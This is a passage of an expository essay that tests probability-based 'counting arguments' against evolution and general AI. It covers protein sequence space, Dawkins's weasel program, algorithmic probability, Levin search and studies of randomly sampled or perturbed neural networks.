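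*The Legacy of the Wistar Conference* (2022), a chapter in a book on mathematical arguments against evolution, rejects the challenges raised at the Wistar meeting but describes how they shaped later ones. A tribute in MacTutor's *Schützenberger's opposition to Darwinism* credits Schützenberger with pointing out that a theory relying on "uniformly randomly occurring mutations" cannot be true. This is correct for mutation without selection, but the biologists at Wistar were defending mutation with selection.

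### From WORD to GENE

Frank Salisbury, a plant physiologist, restated the problem in *Natural Selection and the Complexity of the Gene* (1969). He argued that if every gene is as unique as it appears, chance mutations could not have produced it, and natural selection would have nothing to act on. The astronomer Fred Hoyle later gave what Gyges calls the most memorable version of the argument, in which a tornado assembles a Boeing 747 out of scrap. But a tornado has to assemble the whole plane in one pass, and it doesn't keep the parts that happen to fit. Gyges compares this reasoning to claiming that nobody can live a mile away because nobody has legs a mile long.

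The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith answered Salisbury with a word game. The player turns one word into another by changing one letter at a time, and every intermediate step must also be a word. WORD becomes GENE in four moves, through WORE, GORE and GONE. In *Natural selection and the concept of a protein space*, Maynard Smith (1970) uses words to represent proteins and letters to represent amino acids. Each intermediate protein has to work, because selection usually eliminates a useless one before a second mutation can make it useful. Maynard Smith (1962) had already published the analogy before the Wistar meeting, in *The Limitations of Molecular Evolution*.

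Let N be the number of proteins that one mutation can produce from a working protein, and f the share of these that are at least as good in some environment. Each working protein then has fN working neighbours on average. Maynard Smith argued that if fN is greater than 1, working proteins form a large connected network, which evolution can cross without passing through useless forms. Otherwise, they form small groups separated by useless forms. A protein of 100 amino acids has 1,900 neighbours that differ by one amino acid. Given the genetic code, a single mutation can reach about 1,000 of these, so f has to exceed about one in a thousand for the large network to form.

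Some islands remain even when fN is above 1. Maynard Smith's 1962 essay gives ALLY, ABLY, ABLE and AXLE as an isolated group of words. A note by the book's editor adds that the inaccessible share p of working proteins satisfies p = exp((p − 1)fN). With fN at 1.1, about 82% are out of reach, but at 2 the share falls to 20% and at 5 to under 1%. (The formula assumes that working neighbours are scattered independently of one another.)

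f describes the neighbourhood of a working protein, not all possible sequences. English has a few thousand four-letter words, around 1% of the 456,976 possible strings. Yet of the 100 strings that differ from WORD in one letter, at least ten are words, including CORD, LORD, WARD, WOOD, WORK and WORM. Maynard Smith likewise thought that probably far fewer than one in a thousand of all possible amino-acid sequences work.

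How rare successes are doesn't determine whether they are isolated from one another. Take strings of 100 characters from our typist's 27 symbols, and call a string a success if it is all As, all Bs, or a run of As followed by a run of Bs. There are only 101 successes, about one in 10^141 strings, but we can get from all As to all Bs by changing one letter at a time, with a success at every step. Now number the symbols from 0 to 26 and call a string a success if its numbers add up to a multiple of 27. One string in 27 succeeds, but changing any single character of a success makes it fail, so every success is isolated. A blind search would find this second kind of success almost immediately and the first kind practically never.

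A series of working proteins, each a small change from the last, can guide a search only if the search starts from one of them. Maynard Smith therefore treated the origin of life as a separate problem. The first working proteins had no working predecessors, so the share of all sequences that work might matter a great deal there. Hoyle's tornado is a fairer comparison for that problem than for the evolution of one protein from another.

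### The weasel phrase

A search that starts from nonsense needs another kind of help, a signal that one failure is better than another. The standard illustration comes from the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins's 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*. Its target is METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, a line from *Hamlet* with 28 characters including spaces. There are 27^28 strings of letters and spaces of this length, so random typing takes about 1.2 × 10^40 attempts on average to produce the phrase, which has an improbability of 133 bits.

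Suppose instead that the typist has her assistant again, and redraws only the wrong letters after each attempt. After t rounds, a given position is still wrong with probability (26/27)^t, so the whole phrase is right with probability (1 − (26/27)^t)^28. This exceeds one half from round 99 onwards. To get the average number of rounds, we add up the probabilities that she has not finished after 0, 1, 2 and more rounds:

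Σ_{t≥0} [1 − (1 − (26/27)^t)^28] ≈ 104.6.

About 105 rounds therefore suffice on average. When k letters are wrong, getting another one right takes about 26.5/k rounds, so the total is roughly 26.5 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/28), or about 104. Doubling the phrase's length would multiply the number of possible strings by another 10^40 but add only about 18 rounds.

Dawkins's own program copied a random string many times with occasional errors, chose the copy most like the target, and used that copy as the parent of the next generation. It did not lock letters in place. His three runs took 43, 64 and 41 generations. He did not publish the number of copies or the error rate, but Elsberry, in *The “Weasel” Saga*, wrote a version with 250 copies per generation and a 1 in 27 chance of redrawing each letter. One run reached the target after 41 generations and 10,250 strings.

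Elsberry also calculated how much a single copy improves on its parent. If C of the L letters are correct, there are K symbols, and μ is the chance of redrawing each letter, the expected change in the number of correct letters is

μ(L − C)/K − μC(K − 1)/K.

When 27 of the 28 letters are correct, the average copy has about 0.96 fewer correct letters than its parent. But about 38% of copies keep all 27, so the best of 250 copies is practically never worse than the parent. Random variation does more harm than good here, but the population still advances because the program discards the worse copies. If μ is 1, copies inherit nothing, so the search is blind again.

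| Search for the 28-character phrase | What the searcher learns from a trial | Strings tried |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the whole phrase each time | Whether it is exactly right | 1.2 × 10^40 on average |
| Change one random letter, keep improvements | Whether the match is closer | About 2,900 on average |
| Copy with errors, keep the best of 250 | How many letters match | 10,250 in Elsberry's run |
| Keep correct letters, redraw the rest | Which letters match | About 105 on average |

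The usual objection is that the program already contains the phrase it is supposed to find. Mind Matters' *Dawkins’ Dubious Double Weasel and the Combinatorial Cataclysm* (2022) points to the program's comparison with the line from *Hamlet* and questions whether Dawkins overcame the combinatorial explosion. Dembski and Marks would count the comparison as active information. Dawkins himself called the example misleading in this respect, because evolution has no distant goal and selects only for short-term survival and reproduction.

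The objection is fair if somebody offers the program as a model of how life came to have its particular forms. But storing the target does not explain why the program is fast. The first search in the table also needs a stored copy of the phrase, to check whether an attempt is right, and it still takes 10^40 attempts. The others are faster because their check gives credit for partial matches. The example therefore shows that we cannot work out how long a search will take from the number of possible strings unless we also know what can be learned from a failed attempt.

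A score can also reward partial success without any stored answer. Dawkins later cited programs that evolved simulated spider webs, selecting webs by how many flies they caught. Someone had to choose that score but didn't need to know what the best web looked like.

### Passwords and partial credit

A login screen works like the first row of the table. A well-designed system stores only a scrambled version of the password and scrambles each attempt in the same way. An attempt with one wrong letter gives a result as different from the stored one as gibberish would, so the attacker learns only that the attempt failed. Guessing the password is therefore a needle-in-a-haystack problem. If the password has 28 symbols chosen uniformly at random, an attacker who never repeats a guess needs about 6 × 10^39 attempts on average.

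The counting argument is sound here, and would remain sound even if the attacker were very intelligent, as long as guessing were her only way in.

A small flaw can destroy the protection without reducing the number of passwords. Suppose a system compares the attempt with the password from left to right and stops at the first wrong symbol. Each further correct symbol delays the answer slightly, which helps an attacker just as the clicks helped the burglar with the lock. If she can measure the delays reliably, she needs at most 27 × 28 = 756 attempts. The official reply would not reveal this partial credit, which the designer never intended to give. Anyone who claims that a search resembles password guessing therefore has to consider everything the searcher can measure, not just whether a trial succeeded.

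### How rare working proteins are

Experiments have since tested Eden's first possibility, that useful proteins are common. In *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, Keefe and Szostak (2001) searched proteins with random sequences for any that could bind ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. They attached each protein to the messenger RNA that encoded it, so when a protein stuck to ATP, they could recover its RNA and make more copies for another round of selection.

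Keefe and Szostak searched a library of 6 × 10^12 proteins, each with 80 random amino acids, and found four new ATP-binding proteins, apparently unrelated to one another or to any known biological protein. In ASBMB's *Close to a miracle*, Szostak puts the frequency at about one in 10^11 and comments that "getting function from randomness is hard". Four in six trillion is rarer than that, so the estimate presumably allows for binders that the procedure lost. One in 10^11 is an improbability of about 37 bits, which a test-tube search can easily cover. Since there are about 10^104 sequences of this length, that frequency also implies roughly 10^93 ATP binders.

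These proteins were crude. *Structural Insights into the Evolution of a Non-Biological Protein* notes that one of them, protein 18-19, stays folded and dissolved only when plenty of its binding partner is present. In *Evolutionary optimization of a nonbiological ATP binding protein for improved folding stability*, Chaput and Szostak report that an improved binder was too poorly soluble to characterise, and they then selected for more stable folding. The search had two stages, in which a blind draw found something barely adequate and selection then improved it.

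Binding a molecule is also easier than catalysing a reaction. *Selection and evolution of enzymes* reports new enzymes that join pieces of RNA. The researchers selected these enzymes from a very large library without knowing beforehand how such an enzyme should work. But they randomised only parts of an existing protein scaffold, so we cannot infer from this result how often enzymes occur among entirely random chains.

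The available building blocks also affect how well a search works. *Comparison of the Frequency of Functional SH3 Domains* tested two libraries of a small binding protein, each containing on the order of 10^11 different sequences. The libraries differed in which amino acids could appear at 28 positions. The share of working proteins rose after three rounds of selection in one library but had not risen after five in the other.

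Douglas Axe obtained a far smaller share in *Estimating the Prevalence of Protein Sequences Adopting Functional Enzyme Folds* (2004). He studied a beta-lactamase, an enzyme that bacteria use to break down penicillin. He started from a version that worked only weakly, replaced clusters of ten amino acids at random while preserving the pattern of water-attracting and water-repelling positions, and tested which variants still worked. He calculated from four such experiments that about one in 10^64 sequences with the right pattern would form a working domain, a folding unit of about 150 amino acids. After allowing for the rarity of suitable patterns, he suggested that as few as one in 10^77 of all sequences might perform a given function of this kind.

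The Panda's Thumb's *Axe (2004) and the evolution of enzyme function* (2007) notes that Stephen Meyer, a leading advocate of intelligent design, used Axe's work at a key point in his case. The forum post *Miller: Axe Decisively Confirmed?* disputes a common reading of Axe's result, that only one in 10^74 sequences would do anything useful. It quotes Ann Gauger, who generally defends Axe, as saying that his paper concerned one particular activity in one particular structure. Another post, *Beta-Lactamase, Antibody Enzymes, and Sequence Space*, argues that even the rarity of that activity is unknown, because antibodies with a very different fold seem able to break down the same kind of molecule, and nobody knows how many other folds could.

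The method also makes the exponent sensitive to small errors, which multiply because Axe extrapolated from forty positions to about 150. If each position tolerated 1.5 times as many amino acids as he inferred, the share would be about 10^26 times larger. A comparable estimate for another enzyme, chorismate mutase, is one in 10^23. Keefe and Szostak counted successes directly, which is more reliable, but their requirement was much looser. Both results can be right, because more sequences can bind ATP somehow than can break down penicillin with this fold.

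If the lowest figure for Axe's enzyme were correct, blind sampling of even Eden's 10^52 proteins would have only about a 10^-25 chance of finding it. But bacteria did not have to draw the enzyme from all possible sequences, so we also need to know how well sequences close to the proteins they already had would work.

### Whether small steps connect them

Many proteins that differ only slightly from a working protein also work. In experiments by the biochemist Dan Tawfik, about half of the beta-lactamase variants with three random amino-acid changes still functioned. If the three changes act independently, about 79% of variants with a single change would work, whereas Maynard Smith's condition requires only about one in a thousand. The 79% figure overstates f, because a variant that still functions may be worse than the original, but it exceeds the requirement by a very large margin.

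In the same experiments, almost no variant worked when Tawfik changed 10% of the sequence at random, although an English paragraph with 10% of its letters changed is still mostly readable. Defenders of the rarity argument infer that working proteins are scarcer than readable paragraphs. They may be right, but working proteins could still be well connected. Three changes were about 1% of the sequence, so 10% is about thirty changes. If every three changes halve the number of survivors, only about one variant in a thousand still works after thirty. In evolution, selection acts after every one or two changes, and later changes build on the variants that work, so thirty changes need not succeed all at once.

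Existing proteins also show signs of such paths. Gyges mentions the proteins for red and green colour vision, which are about 96% similar. Producing the green one from random amino acids would be hopeless, but an organism that already has the red one needs only a few changes.

A sceptic can accept all this and still doubt that small steps lead from one fold or kind of function to another. Tawfik's variants were versions of the same enzyme, and the two colour-vision proteins do nearly the same job. In 1970 Maynard Smith left open whether all existing proteins belong to one network or several, and how many useful proteins are inaccessible. He also asked whether evolution sometimes passes through useless sequences, for instance when an organism has a spare copy of a gene that can change without harm. Neither a high density of functional sequences around one enzyme nor a low share of them in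 the whole space settles these questions.

The size of a step also depends on the available moves. Maynard Smith noted that mutations can delete, duplicate or reverse stretches of DNA as well as replace single letters. Reversing the first two letters turns GORE into OGRE in one move, although no single replacement does. A success that is isolated under one set of moves may have neighbours under another, so a measurement of isolation applies only to searches that use the same moves.

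The premise a counting argument needs therefore depends on where the search starts. If the search starts with something that works, and every intermediate must also work, the premise is that successes are isolated, so that no chain of available small steps leads from the starting point to the result in question. If the search starts with failures and can build on them, the premise is that nothing the searcher can measure indicates that a success is near.

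## Whether to count strings, programs or network weights

Even a search that gets no signal when it is close to success may do far better than a count of strings suggests, because its chances depend on how it draws candidates. So far the typist has mostly drawn strings, one character at a time. She could instead type programs at random and read their output, or set a neural network's weights at random and test what it can do. The chance of producing a given text or skill can differ between these methods by a factor with nearly a million digits.

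### Typing a program instead of a text

A typist who presses ten digit keys at random has a 10^-1,000,000 chance of typing the first million digits of pi correctly. If she instead has two keys, 0 and 1, and a computer runs whatever she types as a program, she only needs to type a program that computes those digits. If such a program can be written in 1,000 bits, her chance of typing it is 2^-1000, or about 10^-301. (The length is an assumption, but formulas for pi are short.) This improves her chance by a factor of about 10^999,699, but even with 10^40 trials she would have only about a 10^-261 chance of typing that program, so the search is still hopeless in practice.

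Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, turned this idea into a general measure in the 1960s. The algorithmic probability of a string x is the chance that a general-purpose computer U outputs x when we feed it coin flips as its program:

m(x) = Σ_{p: U(p) = x} 2^(−|p|).

The sum runs over all programs p that output x, and |p| is the length of p in bits. No program may be the beginning of another, which ensures that the probabilities add up to at most 1. If the shortest program for x has K bits, it contributes 2^-K, so m(x) is at least 2^-K. Leonid Levin, whose conservation law Holloway relied on, proved that the longer programs for x together raise this by at most a constant factor. Typing n random bits produces x with probability 2^-n, so typing a random program instead improves the odds by a factor of roughly 2^(n−K). For most strings K is about as large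 as n, so there is practically no improvement.

English prose is more compressible than random noise but less compressible than the digits of pi. On Woodcock and Falletta's keyboard, one random attempt to type the complete works of Shakespeare succeeds with a probability of about 10^-7,450,000. If a compression program could reduce the text's roughly five million characters to one bit each, a random string of bits would match the compressed file with a probability of about 10^-1,500,000.

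How long a program has to be depends on the language. In the Wolfram Language, a programming language for mathematics, the ten characters N[Pi,10^6] produce a million digits. On a keyboard with 100 keys, the chance of typing them is 10^-20, and 10^40 trials would almost certainly succeed. By a standard theorem, switching between two general-purpose languages changes K by at most a constant, because one can put a translator in front of the program. But the constant can be hundreds or thousands of bits, which is enough to decide whether a blind search succeeds. We could even invent a language in which a single key stands for a program of our choice. Counting programs is therefore no more neutral than counting strings, since the result depends on how much useful work the designers of the language have already done.

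### Levin search

Anyone who tries random programs also has to decide when to give up on one, because some programs never stop and no general method can identify all of them. In 1973 Levin described a systematic search that avoids this problem, provided that we can recognise a solution. In each successive phase i, the search runs every program of length L up to i for 2^(i−L) steps and checks any output. In phase 10, for example, a ten-bit program gets one step and a five-bit program gets 32.

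Since no program is the beginning of another, phase i takes at most 2^i steps in total. Suppose a program of K bits produces a solution in t steps. It gets enough time in the first phase for which 2^(i−K) is at least t. The phases up to and including that one take fewer than 4 × 2^K × t steps in total, not counting the time spent checking.

For any fixed program, the factor 2^K stays the same however large the problem becomes. In this sense Levin search is as fast as the best possible method, up to a constant factor, even if nobody has discovered that method yet. But the constant can be enormous. If a solution program runs for a million steps and a machine performs 10^18 steps a second, 2^K × t steps take about 19 minutes for a 50-bit program and about 40 billion years for a 100-bit one. Levin search favors short, fast programs, but it cannot detect when a failed program was nearly right,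 so each additional bit doubles its work.

### Longer programs and the share that work

The number of programs grows exponentially with their length, but the number that do what we want may grow just as fast, so allowing longer programs need not make the wanted ones rarer. In 2002, William Langdon, a computer scientist who works on evolving programs by variation and selection, published proofs about several simple types of computer whose programs contain no loops. For these computers, the share of programs that compute a given function approaches a fixed limit as the programs get longer.

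A toy machine shows how this happens. It has a one-bit memory that starts at 0, and four equally likely instructions: set the memory to 0, set it to 1, copy the input bit into it, or flip it. Each of the first three erases everything that came before, so only the last of these and any flips after it affect the result. Among long programs, one third always output 0, one third always output 1, 4/15 output the input and 1/15 output its opposite. With ten instructions, the shares are already within about one part in a million of these values. With twenty, there are about a million times as many programs, but the share that output the input is still 4/15.

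The limit can be extremely small for a complicated function. In Langdon's model, most long programs produced a constant output because random instructions gradually overwrote the input, and most of the rest computed simple functions. Programs with loops may also never stop. When Langdon and Riccardo Poli simulated a small computer with jumps and conditional branches in 2006, the share of random programs that ever stopped fell towards zero as the programs got longer.

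A counting argument about programs therefore has to estimate the share of successes itself, however large the space is.

### Why simple functions get more weight settings

Many different settings of a neural network's weights also compute the same function. In some networks, each neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. If we double all the weights leading into one of these neurons (including any constant it adds) and halve those leading out, the network computes the same function. We can also reorder the neurons within a layer without changing the function, and 1,000 neurons have about 10^2,568 possible orders.

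These changes are possible for both simple and complicated functions. Simple functions have an advantage mainly because they leave neurons unused. If the weights leading out of a neuron are zero, the weights leading into it can take any value without changing the function.

Suppose a network has 1,000 weights with 16 possible values each. If a simple function requires particular values for only 100 weights, including the zeros that disconnect everything else, then at least 16^-100 of all settings produce it, or about 10^-120. For a complicated function that requires particular values for 900 weights, the fraction might be only about 10^-1,084. This is much like algorithmic probability, with the required weights in place of the program. The 100 required weights amount to 400 bits, and 2^-400 is about 10^-120.

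In 2019 Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis tested for this bias by repeatedly setting the weights of a small network at random and recording which function it computed. The network had seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output, so there were 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions. The simple functions came up many times. If all the functions had been equally likely, even ten billion draws would almost certainly not have produced the same one twice.

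*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard and colleagues, 2020) then tested whether training has the same preference. The researchers trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starting weights, stopped each one when it fitted all the training examples, and counted how often each function appeared. These frequencies agreed fairly well with their estimates of how often each function would appear if they chose at random among all the weight settings that fit the examples. But the estimates rely on an approximation for infinitely wide networks, and Peleg and Hein object in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) that they therefore do not apply to practical ones.

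### Training by guess and check

*Loss Landscapes are all you need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) avoided the approximation by sampling actual networks. Its "guess and check" method is blind search in the strict sense. The method sets every weight to a random number between −1 and 1 and tests the network on the training images. If the network gets any of them wrong, the method discards all the weights and starts again.

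Chiang and colleagues used LeNet, an image-recognition network with more than 10,000 weights. They gave it between 2 and 32 training images from two classes, such as two handwritten digits or two kinds of object. The network was large enough to label all the training images correctly and 10,000 test images wrongly, so it could have overfitted. Yet Chiang and colleagues report that networks found by guess and check did about as well on new images as those trained by gradient descent. They explain this with the "volume hypothesis", on which the weight settings that generalise well take up more of the space of possible weights than those that overfit.

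Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar losses, where loss is the measure of error that training reduces. A network's loss can keep falling after every answer is right, as the network separates the classes more clearly. They noted that gradient descent would do much better without this restriction, because most of the guessed networks had higher losses.

Peleg and Hein also found that the original study's large starting weights had made gradient descent perform worse. They produced 2,000 networks with each method, using 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, as in the original study, gradient descent averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess and check 82.8%. Large starting weights give the network large outputs, so its loss is very low by the time it labels every training image correctly, and it practically stops learning.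 When Peleg and Hein used standard starting weights, gradient descent rose to 96.3%, while guess and check stayed about the same.

These figures suggest that both the architecture and the training method contribute. Chance accuracy on this task is about 50%, so the guessed networks beat chance by more than 30 points without gradient descent. Gradient descent added about 13 more points. It also improved almost every network that guess and check had found, even though those networks already fitted the training images perfectly.

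Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the networks. Making them wider helped gradient descent but made little difference to guess and check, and the probability that a random draw fitted the training images hardly changed. This resembles Langdon's result for programs, since a wider network has far more settings but about the same share of them fit. Adding layers reduced that share, and the guessed networks also did worse on new images. The volume hypothesis is therefore at best part of why networks generalise, at least with so few examples.

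### Few examples, but too many draws

All these experiments used tiny training sets because guessing soon requires too much computation as the set grows. A random function that assigns one of two labels by coin flip fits 16 examples once in 65,536 tries, and 32 examples once in about 4.3 billion. For 1,000 examples, the chance is about 10^-301. The odds are somewhat different for random networks because they produce some functions more often than others, but Peleg and Hein still describe exponential growth in the computation needed.

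A random draw from the weight settings that fit the training data could generalise well and yet be almost impossible to obtain. Suppose a share V of all weight settings computes the correct rule, and every training example is correct. A setting that errs on more than 1% of cases has a probability below 0.99^30,000, or about 10^-131, of fitting 30,000 random examples. On average, settings that err this often but still fit the examples therefore make up less than about 10^-131 of the whole space. If V is 10^-120, as for the simple function above, correct settings outnumber them by more than ten billion to one, so a random choice among the settings that fit will almost certainly be at least 99% accurate.

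But somebody still has to find a setting that fits. If few settings fit besides the correct ones, this takes about 10^120 draws. The number of examples grows with the logarithm of 1/V, so making V ten times smaller requires only about 230 more examples for the same guarantee. The number of draws can grow in proportion to 1/V, so the same change may require ten times as many.

The overfitting parody counts functions. Counting weight settings instead can give the opposite result, because most settings may produce one of the few functions that generalize well.

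Researchers have proved more general versions of this result. Buzaglo and colleagues did so in 2024 for networks whose weights can take only a fixed set of values. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended the proof to deep networks with continuous weights. Suppose that a small network with w neurons per layer and d layers can do the task, and that we draw at random from the weights of a larger network with W neurons per layer and D layers, keeping only settings that fit n examples. Apart from constants and logarithms, the error on new cases is then at most about

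wdWD/n.

If the large network has ten layers of 1,000 neurons and a network with three layers of ten neurons would be enough, wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has around ten million weights. The bound gets worse as the large network grows, but when we add neurons to each layer, it worsens much more slowly than the number of weights increases.

Real data contain mistakes, and a network that fits the data perfectly has to learn the mistakes too. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel et al., 2024) proves that, for networks with two-valued weights, wrong labels do only limited damage to a randomly chosen network that fits them. Madhow and Wang have a similar result for continuous weights. Their proof adds a small device to the correct network that produces a narrow spike at each mislabelled example and barely changes its other answers.

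Madhow and Wang acknowledge that their random learner "cannot be feasibly implemented". They study it to find out how much of a network's ability to generalise does not depend on the training method. Their theorems undermine the claim that most networks that fit the data are useless, but provide no way to find a network that fits a large task.

### The chance of drawing a trained language model

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the difficulty for Pythia 31M, a very small language model with about 31 million weights. They moved away from the trained weights in random directions and measured how far they could go before the model's predictions changed by more than a small fixed amount. From these distances they estimated the size of the region in which the model behaves almost identically, and then the chance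 that the random weights training starts from would already lie in that region. They put this chance at about one in 10^360,000,000, an improbability of around 1.2 billion bits, and compare it to guessing one particular atom in the observable universe correctly 4.5 million times in a row.

The simplest version of Scherlis and Belrose's method almost always underestimates the region's volume by millions of orders of magnitude, because most of that volume lies along a few rare directions in which the region extends very far. They reduce this error by sampling such directions more often, but do not know how much of it remains.

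We can roughly check the estimate for random starting weights by comparing it with random typing. If we store each weight as a 16-bit number, the whole model is a file of about 500 million bits, which random typing would produce with a probability of about 10^-150,000,000. That is enormously higher than the estimate. The estimate may be too low, and the usual starting distribution may also give very little probability to weights like those that training produces. Either way, the exponent depends on how the weights are drawn as well as on the model.

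The region also contains only close copies of a single network, so the estimate leaves out any network that is an equally good language model but makes noticeably different predictions. Counting reorderings of the neurons would add comparatively little, since even ten layers of 1,000 neurons can be ordered in only about 10^25,700 ways. Nobody knows how many different networks would do as well, so the estimate does not give the chance of drawing an equally good language model.

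The measurements are more informative as comparisons. A "poisoned" image classifier, like those Goldstein and colleagues trained to overfit, ended up in a smaller region than a normally trained one. Regions also shrank as the networks learned more during training. Scherlis and Belrose consider this broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis, although they think it is probably false in its strongest form, which says that training draws from all good settings exactly in proportion to their volume.

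### Random changes to a pretrained network

A random search can succeed if it starts from a network that has already learned a lot. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) started with language models that had been pretrained, meaning they had already learned to predict large amounts of text. They made up to 5,000 copies of a model and added different small random numbers to all the weights of each copy. They then tested each copy on a small set of problems, kept the best 50 and had these vote on the answers to new problems. This was a guess-and-check search, since no copy built on the results of another.

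Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion weights, gained 20 percentage points in accuracy on Countdown, a puzzle that involves reaching a target number by arithmetic. The share of random changes that improved performance grew with model size across models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and on some tasks most changes helped. The improved copies usually did better on one task and worse on others. Gan and Isola call the region around a large pretrained model a "thicket" of such specialists, in contrast to the needle in a haystack that a random search faces around an untrained model.

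Gan and Isola tested what pretraining contributes by training a small network to continue several kinds of curves, including straight lines and waves, and then making 1,000 random changes to its weights. Some of the altered networks continued a particular straight line well. Without pretraining, the changes had almost no effect on the shape of the output, and no altered network came close to continuing the line correctly. A network pretrained only on straight lines was already nearly perfect, and the changes did not improve it. When they applied the full method to language models without pretraining, accuracy stayed near zero at every size.

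Much of the improvement also came from fixing the format of answers that the model could already get right. On a set of school-level maths problems, the altered copies of a model with three billion weights together reached 86.7%. Gan and Isola traced 19.0 points of this to problems that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and another 12.3 points to problems that it had got wrong. The original model had therefore found the right answers for about 74 of the 86.7 points.

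Even the new solutions may not depend on good networks lying nearby. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then obtained similar ones without changing any weights. They added random numbers to the scores that a language model gives every possible next token, so that each version of the model had a fixed bias towards some tokens, and again kept the best versions and let them vote. On a set of harder maths problems, this raised Olmo's accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, while random changes to the weights reached 74.7% with the same number of trials. Dufour and colleagues attribute most of the gains to varied outputs, selection and voting. Sampling several answers from the unaltered model and taking a majority vote was often about as good.

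Dufour and colleagues do not rule out a useful structure in the weights around a pretrained model. A follow-up study, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), looked for individual altered copies that were truly better than the original. It made 300 random changes at each of several sizes, selected the 20 best copies and tested them on fresh problems. On the school-level maths problems, it found some real improvements in 12 of 18 models, but on average only about a fifth of the selected copies still beat the original. The rest had apparently done well in the first test by luck.

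In 5,000 trials, a blind search can make up for about 12 bits of improbability, whereas the estimate for drawing even the tiny Pythia model from scratch was over a billion bits. Pretraining, which corrects the weights step by step, had already made up for nearly all of the improbability, so little was left to chance. Gan and Isola found that the gains level off with more guesses and larger models, and they suspect that going much further would mean leaving the thicket and searching where good solutions are rare again.

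## How rare and how hard to reach general capability is

Pretraining had made good solutions common in the neighbourhood that Gan and Isola searched. Nobody knows how common capable systems are among all programs or all weight settings. A counting argument against general AI needs an upper limit on the number of capable systems, like the limit that the size of the English vocabulary set on the number of meaningful strings of text.

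General capability is a threshold that many different systems might meet. About eight billion people meet it, each with a different brain, and machines could presumably meet it in ways that no human brain does. The number of systems that could meet it depends on where we set the threshold, since far more systems could do most office work passably than could outdo the best specialist in every field.

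### Bounding the number of successes

Once somebody has found a working program, it is easy to set a lower limit on the share of programs that work. As with algorithmic probability, one working program of k bits guarantees a share of at least 2^-k. An upper limit is much harder to establish because it is a claim about every program, including those nobody has written.

Even a proof that every capable program is long would not establish the limit. For example, let a 1,000-bit string count as a success if no program of 980 bits or fewer outputs it. Every success then needs a program of at least 981 bits, but no more than about one string in 500,000 fails, so flipping a coin 1,000 times would almost certainly produce a success.

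The argument against enumeration is stronger because it specifies the search. Suppose we list all programs in order of length and test each one. Testing every program of K bits takes about 2^K tests, which is 10^90 for 300 bits and 10^301 for 1,000. With 10^40 tests, we would reach only about 133 bits, or less than 17 characters of ordinary program text. If the shortest capable program is longer than a few hundred bits, the search fails no matter how many longer programs would work, because it never reaches them. Skipping ill-formed programs would help a little. If a grammar halved the number of bits per character, the same number of tests would reach 33 characters.

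The premise about length is very plausible for ordinary programming languages, since hardly anyone expects a 50-character program to be generally capable. But the argument rules out only this method, which no AI company uses.

### What Chaitin's theorem rules out

That premise is hard to prove. Chaitin (1974) applied the theory of program length to mathematical proof and found a limit, L, such that no proof can show that a specific string has a complexity above L. This limit kept ICBTheory from proving particular data incompressible.

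*Surprises in Logic* (Baez 2016) explains why there is a limit L such that no string can be proved to have a complexity above L. Consider a program that goes through all possible proofs in order, stops at the first one showing that some string has a complexity above L, and prints that string. The program needs a fixed number of bits to generate and check proofs, plus about log2 L bits to write down L. If the fixed part takes 20,000 bits and L is 20,100, the whole program has about 20,014 bits. If it ever stopped, it would print a string that had been proved to need more than 20,100 bits, which is a contradiction, so no such proof exists.

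The barrier, L, is surprisingly low. According to Baez, Chaitin claims that for one version of LISP it is at most N + 2,359 bits, where N is the length of a program that encodes the axioms. When Baez asked a programmer about more ordinary programming languages, the programmer guessed a few kilobytes. nLab points out that a system may be able to prove that all but finitely many strings have complexity above L, but it cannot prove this of any particular string. Chaitin's *Elegant Lisp Programs* applies the same reasoning to programs and concludes that nobody can prove that a particular large program is the shortest one that produces its output.

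This explains why a long program doesn't prove that a problem is hard, since a much shorter one might also solve it. But the theorem doesn't settle whether the premise about enumeration can be proved, because that premise needs a lower bound of only a few hundred bits, and the barrier may lie at tens of thousands of bits. The practical obstacle is that a proof would have to exclude about 2^400 programs, including many that run for a very long time before they output anything.

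The theorem also concerns programs that print one fixed string, whereas a capable program responds to whatever it encounters. We can sometimes prove lower bounds on the length of programs that respond to input. Legg (2018), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers programs that predict the next bit of a sequence. Given any such predictor, we can build a sequence that it gets entirely wrong by running it and always writing the opposite of what it predicts. Generating this sequence takes only the predictor and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that eventually learns every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore be at least about n bits long, even with unlimited data and computing time.

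No enumeration could find general capability if it required learning every sequence of complexity up to a million bits, but people don't meet that standard. The output of a good cipher with a secret key can have a complexity of only a few thousand bits, and nobody learns to predict it by looking at it. Legg also shows that a very simple predictor can learn some sequences at any level of complexity, such as a long random string that repeats forever. The predictor only has to detect the repetition, because the string is in the data.

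A test for general capability would put an upper limit on the length of the shortest capable program. Suppose somebody writes a program that checks whether another program is generally capable. We could combine it with Levin search and run the first candidate that passes, which would give us a capable program only slightly longer than the test. That program would probably take longer than the lifetime of the stars to answer its first question. Anyone who claims that the shortest capable program is enormous must therefore either deny that a short test exists or count only programs that run reasonably fast.

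### A short learner and a lot of data

People who build AI systems write a learning program rather than the finished system, and the data supply most of the rest. The researcher Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a published program for training small language models, defines and trains a model in about 600 lines. At 40 characters a line and 8 bits a character, that is roughly 200,000 bits. The program can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million weights. At 16 bits per weight, those take up about two billion bits, so the trained weights are about 10,000 times as long as the program.

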